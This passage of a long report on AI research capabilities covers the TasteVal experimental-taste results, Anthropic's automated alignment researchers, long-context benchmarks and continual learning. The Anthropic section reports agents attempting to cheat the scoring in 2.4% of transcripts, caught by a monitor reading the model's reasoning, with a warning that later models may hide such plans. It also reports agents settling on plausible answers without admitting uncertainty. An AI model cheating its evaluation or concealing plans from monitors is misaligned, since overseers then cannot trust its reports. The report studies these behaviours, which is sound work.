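| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
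| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the standard software, Opus 5.5 is the only model whose interval lies entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from all scores gives almost the same result, 2.25. The intervals are wide mainly because the tasks differ so much. A different set of eight tasks could raise or lower every model's multiplier together, so Sherburn is more confident in the trend than in any single model's value.

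The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6–54) until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7–5.0) since then. The statistical test places the change at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December, although in about half of the resampled data sets it falls at a different model. The recent rate is estimated from less than a year of releases. GPT-5.2 had a multiplier of 0.28 and Opus 5.5 has 2.30, about three doublings in a little over nine months.

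AI progress in general also sped up around this time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. But a twofold acceleration would cut a doubling time of 14 months to 7, not to 3. Sherburn also plotted the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of the date, which should remove any change due only to faster general progress. The break remained, with the multiplier doubling every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards.

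### Why the same runs also show no acceleration

Final scores suggest steadier progress than the other measure, though both come from the same runs. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4–29.8) across the whole period, and Sherburn found no significant change of pace.

The difference arises because early experiments in a run bring large gains and later ones bring small gains. Near the end, a slightly higher score can represent many hours of work. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose about 2.4 times and the compute multiplier about 4 times. Among the best models, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by only 13%, but the compute multiplier rose about 2.7 times.

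This could make steady growth look like acceleration, as a simple model shows. Suppose an expert scores 1 after 40 hours, and halving the time lowers the score by 0.2, to 0.8 after 20 hours and 0.6 after 10. Suppose also that AI models follow the same curve at different speeds, so that an AI model with final score s has a compute multiplier of 2^((s − 1)/0.2). Finally, suppose that final scores double every 14.6 months throughout.

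| Final score rises | Compute multiplier rises | Average doubling time of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.25 to 0.5 | from 0.07 to 0.18 | 11.7 months |
| from 0.5 to 1 | from 0.18 to 1 | 5.8 months |
| from 1 to 2 | from 1 to 32 | 2.9 months |

Only the compute multiplier accelerates in this example. The example can't show that this is what happened, because the exact doubling times depend on the value 0.2 and real runs don't follow a single smooth curve. But a gradual bend like this could also pass the statistical test for a break, which compares a fit of two straight lines with a fit of one. The bend could also remain when the horizontal axis shows general capability instead of time. On the other hand, final scores may have sped up by too little to detect with eight tasks. The best candidate for a break in that series also falls on 11 December 2025, with a p-value of 0.12.

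A laboratory that is short of chips cares how much compute good judgement saves, and by that measure the recent gains are large. Final scores are a better guide to whether AI will find much better solutions than people, and on those Opus 5.5 leads the best experts by 14%. P-Zero designed the tasks so that the best possible score would be far beyond the experts', so the limits of known methods, rather than of the tasks, may have held scores down. If so, a high compute multiplier means that a model reaches the limit of those methods sooner, and going further would take a new idea.

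### Noise and failed predictions

The transcripts show a weakness in Fable 5.1 that the multipliers don't reflect. The strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

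Skipping repeats is risky when a researcher tries many variations. If 20 variations perform equally well and their scores differ only by chance, the best will on average look almost two standard deviations better than the typical one. A researcher who never repeats a run would then build on that variation. The habit probably did Fable little harm in TasteVal, because Sherburn chose tasks with low noise in the scoring. It would do more harm in research where results vary widely from run to run.

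Models are also still poor at predicting results. Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked models to predict each score from the experiment's description and the results so far. An error of 1 means the prediction missed by as much as scores in that run had typically changed between consecutive experiments. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61, and chance variation makes an average below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed roughly half of the gap between these two numbers. Since GPT-4 Turbo, the error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Better prediction is therefore unlikely to explain most of the jump in the compute multiplier, unless small gains in accuracy save a lot of compute.

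Longer thinking seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. Sherburn then required it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. Under this rule, Opus 5.0 often wrote down numerical predictions and stopping conditions in advance, as a careful scientist would. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before on six tasks, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement.

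### When nobody supplies the score

All the results so far come from tasks with a clear score that the Researcher could check after every submission. People doing frontier research usually have to invent their own measure of progress, and it may be a bad one. Sherburn imitated this on four tasks by removing the validation data and the scoring function. The Researcher knew only that its work would be scored on hidden data.

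Losing the score roughly halved both models' multipliers, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, although neither drop was statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts could see the score, so these figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people working without it. The models nearly always built a substitute test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the hidden score badly. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would look like and found similar public data. That strategy is better, and noticing it requires some judgement about what the task is for.

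Both models lost a similar share of their multiplier, so Sherburn found no sign that progress is slower when the score is missing. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and an evaluator would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

### Whether optimising a score counts as taste

A sceptic could say that TasteVal measures how well a model improves a metric rather than its taste. Zvi Mowshowitz expresses a similar reservation in *AI #189*, in his summary of that week's benchmark news: "AIs are good at the type of research taste we can measure."

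Sherburn's own analysis of the work's originality partly supports the sceptic. A language model searched the literature and sorted 540 official submissions from 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe and adjusted its settings. "Composed" ones combined published components in a way that nobody had published. "Modified" ones changed the structure of at least one component, and "Invented" ones contained a component found nowhere in the literature. Most of the weaker runs were Tuned, and most of the runs with a multiplier above 0.5 were Composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 540 was Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, including failed ones.

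But the experts invented nothing either. Their submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Even if experts invented something in 5% of their runs, a set of 24 runs would contain no invention more than a quarter of the time, so TasteVal can't show whether people are more inventive than models. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is a poor setting for invention, and combining known methods was sensible. The labels are evidence that a high score doesn't require original insight, but not that models lack it.

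The scores also reflect a kind of judgement, not only patient searching, although the models use it to improve a score that somebody else chose. Older models such as o1 often settled for small adjustments to their first working solution, which takes very little judgement, and the experts overtook them within a few hours. Newer models more often kept improving late in the run. After 30 hours of chip time, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved their chosen submission, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

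AI's success on TasteVal is still hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI had barely sped up seven long-running public optimisation efforts. The age of the problems may explain the difference. TasteVal's tasks are new, so a good researcher can make many gains by combining existing methods. Contributors to a chess engine or a compression contest made those gains years ago. If this is right, AI should speed up research most on new problems, and much less where people have already tried all the standard ideas.

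Sherburn lists further reasons why the results could mislead in either direction. The tasks need only one chip, usually take less than ten minutes to score, and require no coordination with colleagues, so a model might do worse in a real laboratory. But a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and a laboratory that spent more might get better results. Future growth could be faster than the measured rate if developers start to train directly for experimental taste. It could be slower if the next gains depend on new ideas, or if question choice improves more slowly. There is some evidence for this last concern, because tests of question choice show no comparable rise so far.

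The distinction has already affected public forecasts. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks fully self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He cited TasteVal and recent mathematics that looks creative as reasons. TasteVal supports only part of that argument, because people chose all eight problems and defined success on each.

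### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that gave agents a similar loop with much cheaper trials. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten unwanted behaviours out of small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

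Five agents worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of what the other agents had tried, then chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and began again. Unlike TasteVal's Researcher, these agents wrote their own code, so the results depend on programming skill as well as judgement.

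Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the remaining gap it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. If a model starts at 0.6 and training brings it to 0.9, the method has closed 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, or 75%. They took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

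For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved every benchmark and left the model's general abilities intact.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result. Someone else implemented and scored each idea, and the researcher had no chance to fix it, though an idea that fails on its first trial may need only a small correction. The agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would still average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean by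 luck alone. The unseen benchmark partly guards against this, since luck on one set of tests shouldn't carry over to another.

The comparison also depends heavily on whether the agents are measured against the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%, which would mean that one researcher closed well over half of the gap without seeing any results. TasteVal is the better guide to how models compare with people, because its experts could react to their results.

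The experiment is more informative about how much the starting idea matters. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs with a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This may mean that the agents no longer need human guidance, as Chen and colleagues suggest. It may also mean that a starting idea matters little when a trial takes half an hour and the agent can abandon the idea after testing it. If each experiment took a month, a bad start would waste far more time.

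Like most of the strong runs in TasteVal, the agents mainly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. They could produce less familiar methods when they had to. In two extra runs, a language model rejected every proposal it rated as not novel enough, and the winning methods got novelty ratings of 64 and 66, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. A language model's rating is weak evidence of originality, but the result suggests that agents stay close to the literature partly because doing so gets good results.

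Some agents also tried to cheat to get a good score. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for later models. Interpreting an experiment includes reporting it honestly, so a laboratory that relies on agents for the whole loop also has to check for cheating.

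The method also worked on one much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its safety training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This partly answers the objection that such results apply only to toy models, although Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

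In every case, people had decided what the agents should measure. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' improvements carried over to other tests of the same behaviour only when the agents had to improve on several benchmarks that measured it in different ways, rather than on a single one. People had chosen and validated those benchmarks, which was an important part of the research, before the agents started.

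## Using broad context within one task

The agents in Anthropic's experiment started with a defined behaviour to fix and a survey of earlier methods, but people at work often have to find out for themselves what is relevant to a task. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to draft a renewal offer for a customer. The assistant has to retrieve the current price from the contract, and combine facts from dozens of support tickets to work out how often the service failed that year. A good assistant would also notice an old email in which a colleague promised the customer a discount, even though the manager never mentioned one. If no such email exists, the assistant might still suspect that somebody promised something by phone, and ask.

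Retrieval, combination, noticing and seeking differ in how much the request helps. In retrieval, the question's wording points to the answer, so a system can succeed by matching the two. Combination takes several matches and some reasoning. Noticing a discount that nobody has mentioned takes some idea of what usually affects a renewal price, because the request gives the assistant nothing to match. Seeking, such as asking about a phone call, requires forming that idea without any text to prompt it. A perfect retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that a system would ask when it needs to.

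### How models handle long input

A language model uses the text in its context window through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant every earlier token is and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then blends information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. If one useful token scores d points higher than n equally useless ones, its weight is

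e^d / (e^d + n).

With 1,000 useless tokens, a lead of 6.9 points gives the useful token half the total weight. With a million, the same lead gives it only 0.1%, and it would need a lead of 13.8 to get half. Tokens that look almost as relevant as the useful one reduce its weight more. If ten tokens have the same score as the useful one, it gets at most an eleventh of the weight, even in a short text. This is only a rough picture, because real models run many such comparisons in parallel and in sequence, but it suggests why both length and distraction can lower accuracy.

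Adding text to the input can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), it made models write up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, four models' scores fell by 9% to 15%.

Context windows have grown quickly. In January, *CorpusQA* (2026) still gave 128,000 tokens as the limit for most models. By November, *Unsatz* (2026) listed nine current models. Eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, accepted about a million tokens, and the ninth, Grok 4.6, accepted 500,000.

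A model's effective length, the longest input it can still use well, may be much shorter than its context window. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier findings that made this widely known. Models in 2024 often missed information in the middle of a long text, and the effective length of most models rarely exceeded half the advertised length. Those findings are now out of date, at least for retrieval.

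### Scores for finding and combining facts

A common retrieval test hides several similar requests, such as requests for poems on the same topic, in a long conversation and has the model reproduce the reply to one of them. OpenAI reports that with eight such requests in conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that retrieval now works across nearly the whole context window.

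Even models that retrieve facts well find it harder to combine them. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered every question that depended on one fact, in texts of up to a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens). When a question depended on two facts, it scored 93% at that length, and other strong models lost more. On CorpusQA questions that require calculations across a whole collection of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 80% at 128,000 tokens to 51% at a million tokens.

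*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight input lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens. It separates basic operations (retrieval, aggregation and multi-step reasoning) from applied tasks, such as answering questions from documents, learning from examples and understanding code. Each score is an average across lengths, weighted toward longer inputs. In the average up to a million tokens, the range above 512,000 gets about half the weight.

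| Model | Basic, up to 128K | Basic, up to 1M | Applied, up to 128K | Applied, up to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69 | 46 | 70 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 77 | 73 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 59 | 64 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 79 | 66 | 56 |

The gains on inputs up to a million tokens are large, but some of them may come simply from bigger context windows. Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input that was too long for a model, so models with small windows never saw some of the evidence. On inputs up to 128,000 tokens, which largely avoid this problem, Claude gained 20 points on basic operations but only three on applied tasks, while the GPT models barely changed on either. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so this doesn't prove that applied use is improving more slowly. But Claude's gain on basic operations was a very poor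 predictor of its gain on applied tasks.

Models also rank differently on basic operations than on applied tasks. With contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 came third on basic operations and twelfth on applied tasks, while Kimi K2.6 came eighteenth on basic operations and sixth on applied tasks. Across all 26 models, scores on code understanding were almost unrelated to scores on retrieval.

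### What makes a text hard at a given length

Qin and colleagues tried to measure what makes some long texts harder than others of the same length. They collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and recorded three properties of each question. Scope is the share of the text that contains the evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

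For example, suppose the evidence in a 100,000-token text consists of two 500-token passages, and the span from the start of the first to the end of the second is 50,000 tokens. Scope is 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%. Dispersion is 49,000 / 99,000, or about 0.49. If the question is which of two films came out first, the model can look up the two dates independently and then compare them, so the depth is two.

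Greater scope, depth and dispersion were each associated with lower scores, though the effects were small. From the easier quarter of questions to the harder quarter, scores fell by 2.1 points for scope, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion, compared with 1.7 for length. Qin and colleagues describe the loss from added length as sharp when the evidence is scattered, but it was 2.0 points, compared with 1.1 when the evidence was close together. The difficulties do add up, and questions that were above the median on all three properties, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below average. Qin and colleagues tested four models, none of them a flagship, and the strongest models may respond differently.

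Distraction can have a much larger effect. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long and had them find a run of five words that met five conditions. When the words had to contain particular letter patterns, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 93% of lists. After the researchers altered about a quarter of the words so that each met one of the conditions, the model's score fell to 5%.

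In another version, the five words had to be in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 found 97% of the runs, but only 1% after Jain and Velingker scattered eight near-misses through the list. When they put the same near-misses next to the correct run, its score rose to 98%. The model evidently struggled to check similar candidates that were far apart.

The collapse is less severe than it looks, because models could write at most 16,000 tokens and most failures came from reaching that limit. A model that could write a short program would solve the puzzle immediately. But ordinary records also contain many near-matches, such as successive drafts of a contract, and no short program can tell which draft the two sides meant to sign.

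Learning from long material seems harder still. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can pick up new knowledge from the input and apply it. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with less than 4,000 tokens of material and 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. Part of the drop is probably unrelated to the context window, since longer material usually contains more to learn.

### When the records don't fit in the window

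Suppose an organisation has a billion tokens of email, documents and call transcripts, and its model has a context window of a million tokens, so it can view 0.1% of the records at once. If the window held a random sample, the model would have a one in a thousand chance of seeing any particular passage, and about a one in a million chance of seeing two unrelated passages together. The result therefore depends on which passages are selected for the window, however well the model reads them.

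Reading all the records would take 1,000 full context windows. At OpenAI's standard price for Astra of $10 per million input tokens, that would cost $10,000 per question. A window ten times larger would still hold only 1% of the records. Developers therefore use several workarounds, each of which can lose information.

**Search.** *AgenticRAG* (2026) describes an agent for company files that searches the whole collection, looks for a pattern inside promising documents and then opens the text around a chosen line. This takes little compute, but the search has to be very selective. A billion tokens make two million passages of 500 tokens each, and a million-token window holds 2,000 of them. If the search wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant passages, it returns about 20,000, ten times what the window holds. The agent also has to choose the right query. A search for "discount" may miss an email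 that offers to "take care of you on price".

Summaries would have to shrink every million tokens to a thousand to fit the whole billion tokens into one window, and whoever writes them has to decide what matters before knowing the question. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in long programming sessions, when a model fills its window and condenses the work so far. OpenAI acknowledges that each round of condensing can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves.

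**Notes.** OpenAI's experimental alternative lets Astra carry notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. Astra can then recover a test result it didn't write down, but only if something prompts it to look. Notes that last beyond the task raise further problems, which fall under learning on the job.

**Sub-agents.** A lead agent can divide the records among other agents, each with its own window, and read their reports. A thousand sub-agents could read the whole billion tokens. But if each reports back in a thousand tokens, the lead agent again sees only 0.1% as much text as the records contain. Facts that matter only in combination are the easiest to lose. One sub-agent may read a promise to compensate a customer for outages while another reads the list of outages, and each may leave out what it read because it seems unimportant alone.

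### Finding what matters in a company's records

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat et al., 2026) tested agents on a fictional financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. For some questions, the question itself or a company document stated every rule the agent needed. One such question was what percentage of customers in each size class still had an urgent ticket open. Other questions depended on a fact that no question or document stated, though the company's other records contained evidence of it.

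One of the hidden facts was how much credit the company owed a customer, Dovewood Analytics, for poor service. The contract record showed zero, but near the end of a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points off for every month of the contract in which the customer opened an urgent ticket, up to fifteen. The agent had to find this promise and then check the tickets. Dovewood had opened urgent tickets in four months, which would make 20%, so the 15% limit applied. The twelve agents, each combining one of six models with one of two programs, answered correctly in 10 of 36 attempts.

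| Model | Rules stated, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) | Hidden facts, without code (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet 5 matched Fable 5.1 when it had the rules and did far worse when it didn't. Running code raised Astra's score on questions with stated rules from 8 to 24, because a script can go through thousands of records and return only the result. It made no clear difference on the hidden facts, because the relevant records have to be identified before a script can combine them.

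The agents almost always got two questions wrong. In one, a customer had received three renewal offers, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. The agents identified the right offer once in 36 attempts. Random picks would have been right about 12 times, so the agents were being misled rather than guessing. In the other, the company had moved its engineering plans to a new project and stopped updating the old one, and no agent gave the right answer. The four agents built on Fable 5.1 and Astra apparently stopped once they found a plausible answer, since they made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on any of the others and never said that they didn't know.

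The results come from one invented company, and Gruenbaum and colleagues work for the firm that developed the benchmark. They didn't test people, so nobody knows how many of the questions a competent employee would get right. The salesperson's remark is unrelated to the rest of the call, which may make it easier to spot. The word "actually" in a question about what credit a customer is owed also helps, because it suggests that the official record is wrong, a hint a busy manager probably wouldn't give.

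Agents also have to use a source correctly once they find it. *WorkSurface-Bench* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to choose between documents, tables and maps of how files depend on one another. Even when the test steered them almost perfectly to the right kind of source, they answered only 56% to 75% of questions correctly. Some of the remaining errors may still come from selecting the wrong information, because an agent that knows the answer is in a table can pick the wrong row.

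### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Every answer in Era by Eon was somewhere in the company's systems, but much of what employees know is not recorded there. *Hivemind* (2026) attributes this mainly to people being too busy to explain what they know, and to technical or remote workplaces offering few chances to pass it on in informal conversation. Some employees also hide knowledge deliberately, for instance because they compete with colleagues. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues that agents have no access to knowledge that people acquire by taking part in a workplace, and that senior staff already spend a lot of time passing it on to newcomers. It proposes writing this knowledge down in small units that agents can act on.

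Both works are proposals, not measurements, but if they are right, who uses an agent may matter as much as which agent they use. A long-serving programmer who knows why the team abandoned an obvious design can mention the reason in the request, while a newcomer can't and may not notice when the agent proposes the same design again. But the newcomer has more to gain from what the agent can find in the files. A company could learn which effect is larger by giving the same agent to both groups and comparing their results with those of colleagues who work without it.

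Agents can infer some unwritten conventions from the traces they leave. In one Era by Eon question, an old report listed a salesperson's deals with an amount for each, but not the rules for calculating the amounts. The agent had to infer the rules and apply them to current data. Fable 5.1 and Astra succeeded in all 12 of their attempts, and the other models failed in all of theirs. The two models could infer the rules because the report contained examples. A decision that people made in conversation may leave no trace, in which case an agent can only learn about it by asking.

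Asking good questions takes judgement about other people. In early 2025, Steve Newman's Second Thoughts essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gave the example of planning a child's summer, where the planner has to work out what to ask parents, friends and carers, when to chase them for an answer and when to make an assumption. OpenAI now claims that Astra fills in routine gaps itself and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI illustrates this with examples instead of a score, so forecasters have no rate of progress to use.

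### Whether longer context drives general progress

Epoch AI raises the possibility that gains on its capabilities index come largely from increases in the length of context over which models can reason coherently. If so, better use of context would be a common cause of progress in the other lagging capabilities, and a forecaster could track it instead of each one separately.

Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, which offers some support for this. The developer Simon Willison notes that this run was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000 with the standard harness. But this is only one benchmark, and forgetting is especially harmful in a game where earlier moves reveal the rules.

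A longer context can make a model perform worse if it doesn't filter out irrelevant material. In *FronTalk* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did better at building websites over a long conversation when it could see only the most recent part, even if that part was limited to 10,000 tokens. Newer models may be less easily distracted.

Newman's essay instead describes the gap as a lack of several skills: sensing what information might exist, judging which sources to trust, ignoring what is irrelevant and knowing when to get help. A larger context window supplies none of these. Era by Eon supports this view. Sol and Astra can both take in about a million tokens, but with code Sol found 2 of 24 hidden facts and Astra found 12, so something other than window size made the difference.

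The same comparison also suggests that agents can get better at judging what is relevant. Astra beat Sol by only two on questions with stated rules, but on hidden facts the score rose from almost nothing to half within one generation. Claude agents had also noticed an unusual row of repeats in viral DNA without being told to look for one. Two models are too few to estimate a growth rate, and longer projects add the separate problem of drift over many steps. But the evidence so far fits a capability that lags and may be improving quickly, except where nothing in the records gives an agent a reason to doubt the first plausible answer.

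## Learning on the job

A language model whose weights stay fixed after release begins its thousandth assignment with the same abilities as its first. If an agent finds a salesperson's promise in a company's call recordings, it will have to find it again next month unless something preserves what it learned. New employees remember most of what they learn on the job without trying. After six months, they know which customers complain, which reports nobody reads and what their manager will send back, and they work faster and better than in their first week.

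Continual learning is still possible if something outside the weights changes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) represents a learner by its weights θ and by everything it stores elsewhere, s. After an experience e, an update rule U produces new versions of both:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e).

If the weights stay fixed, only s can change. It may be material still in the context window or notes kept in separate storage.

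### Context, notes and weights

The simplest way for a model to keep its experience is to leave it all in the context window, where the model can refer to its own attempts and the user's corrections as it writes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) found that this works within a session. When he wrote essays with a model, its early suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, it could make good suggestions for the next one. The model lost all of this when the session ended.

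A million-token context window would hold roughly three weeks of what a person reads and hears at work. This assumes 100 words a minute for eight hours, which comes to 48,000 words, or about 64,000 tokens, a day. Six months of work would come to about eight million tokens. Future windows may well hold that much, but the model would have to process all of it again for each new task, and irrelevant material can lower its accuracy.

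Notes take up less space. An agent, or a program working alongside it, writes down facts, lessons or procedures, and later loads the relevant ones into the context window. Some agents write "skills", reusable instructions for a kind of task. As within a single task, a note can leave out the important detail or go unread. Over months it can also go out of date, and do harm if the agent still applies it. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the optimisation.

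Training on new experience changes the model's weights, so it behaves differently without looking anything up. This method comes closest to acquiring a skill, but the same weights support many abilities, so improving one can damage another. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

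A model with a single weight w shows why. Suppose an old task works best at w = 1 and a new one at w = 3, and the error on each is the squared distance from its best value. Training only on the new task moves w to 3 and raises the old task's error from 0 to 4. Replay mixes old examples into the training. With equal shares of both tasks, it would move w to 2, leaving an error of 1 on each. Adding a second weight for the new task removes both errors, provided the system uses the right weight for each task. Real models have billions of weights, so they have much more room for both tasks, but they also have too many old abilities to retest them all after every update.

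### The argument that this gap delays automation

Patel made his case in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours on small tools for his podcast that used language models. He rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, short, self-contained tasks that should have suited them.

Patel's first premise is that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence. His second is that language models don't improve this way, since a user can do little more than rewrite the instructions. He compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one written notes on what went wrong, so that nobody learns to play.

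The third premise is that the available substitutes are too weak. Text summaries lose tacit knowledge, and Patel's human editors became very good without anyone building a training environment for each part of their work. If all three premises hold, AI can do many of the tasks in a job and still be unable to take it over. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

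Some experts told AISI that AGI would be impossible without continual learning, a stronger claim than Patel's. AISI itself thought that current systems arguably have no natural mechanism for learning continually and autonomously.

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who replied to Patel, thought that something else usually held the models back. In programming, he thought, they failed to match people who had three hours, typically because they were bad agents or confused. Progress since then supports him, at least for work that starts from scratch. On TasteVal, models with fixed weights eventually matched or beat the experts. But everyone in TasteVal was new to the problem, so six months on the same team would not have helped. Patel's premise is more plausible for jobs where that experience would help, such as editing for a particular audience.

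If models could learn on the job, later progress could also be faster. Copies of one model could merge what they had learned, which people can't do, so the model might in effect learn every job at once. In June 2025 Patel thought such a system could become superintelligent quite rapidly, but by December expected more gradual progress, with companies releasing partial versions in 2026 and human-level continual learning taking perhaps another five to ten years.

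### Possible ways around it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested training models specifically to learn from what is in their context. AI Frontiers, which quotes him, calls the use of long contexts in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion" that isn't practical over weeks or months. The eight-million-token estimate suggests that context length may be a temporary obstacle. It doesn't answer Patel's saxophone objection, because even a complete record of somebody's practice is no substitute for practising. How much this matters depends on how much of a job is like playing the saxophone, which may be rather little for programming or accounting.

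Frequent retraining is another possible substitute. One of the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, replied to Patel that developers could add a round of training on recent workplace data every week and eventually every day. Greenblatt thought this could resemble human learning, in which people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. The two main weaknesses he saw were that models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example.

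Greenblatt expected developers to compensate with more data and computing power. He estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as efficiently as the best humans with a similar amount of computing, the extra computing would make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as people do.

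AI Frontiers raises the hope of a single advance in on-the-job learning, on the scale of the first reasoning models. It cites the attention leading companies now give the problem, which is evidence of effort but not of how hard the problem is. Patel objects that such abilities rarely arrive complete. GPT-3 could learn from examples in its context in 2020, and researchers are still improving that ability.

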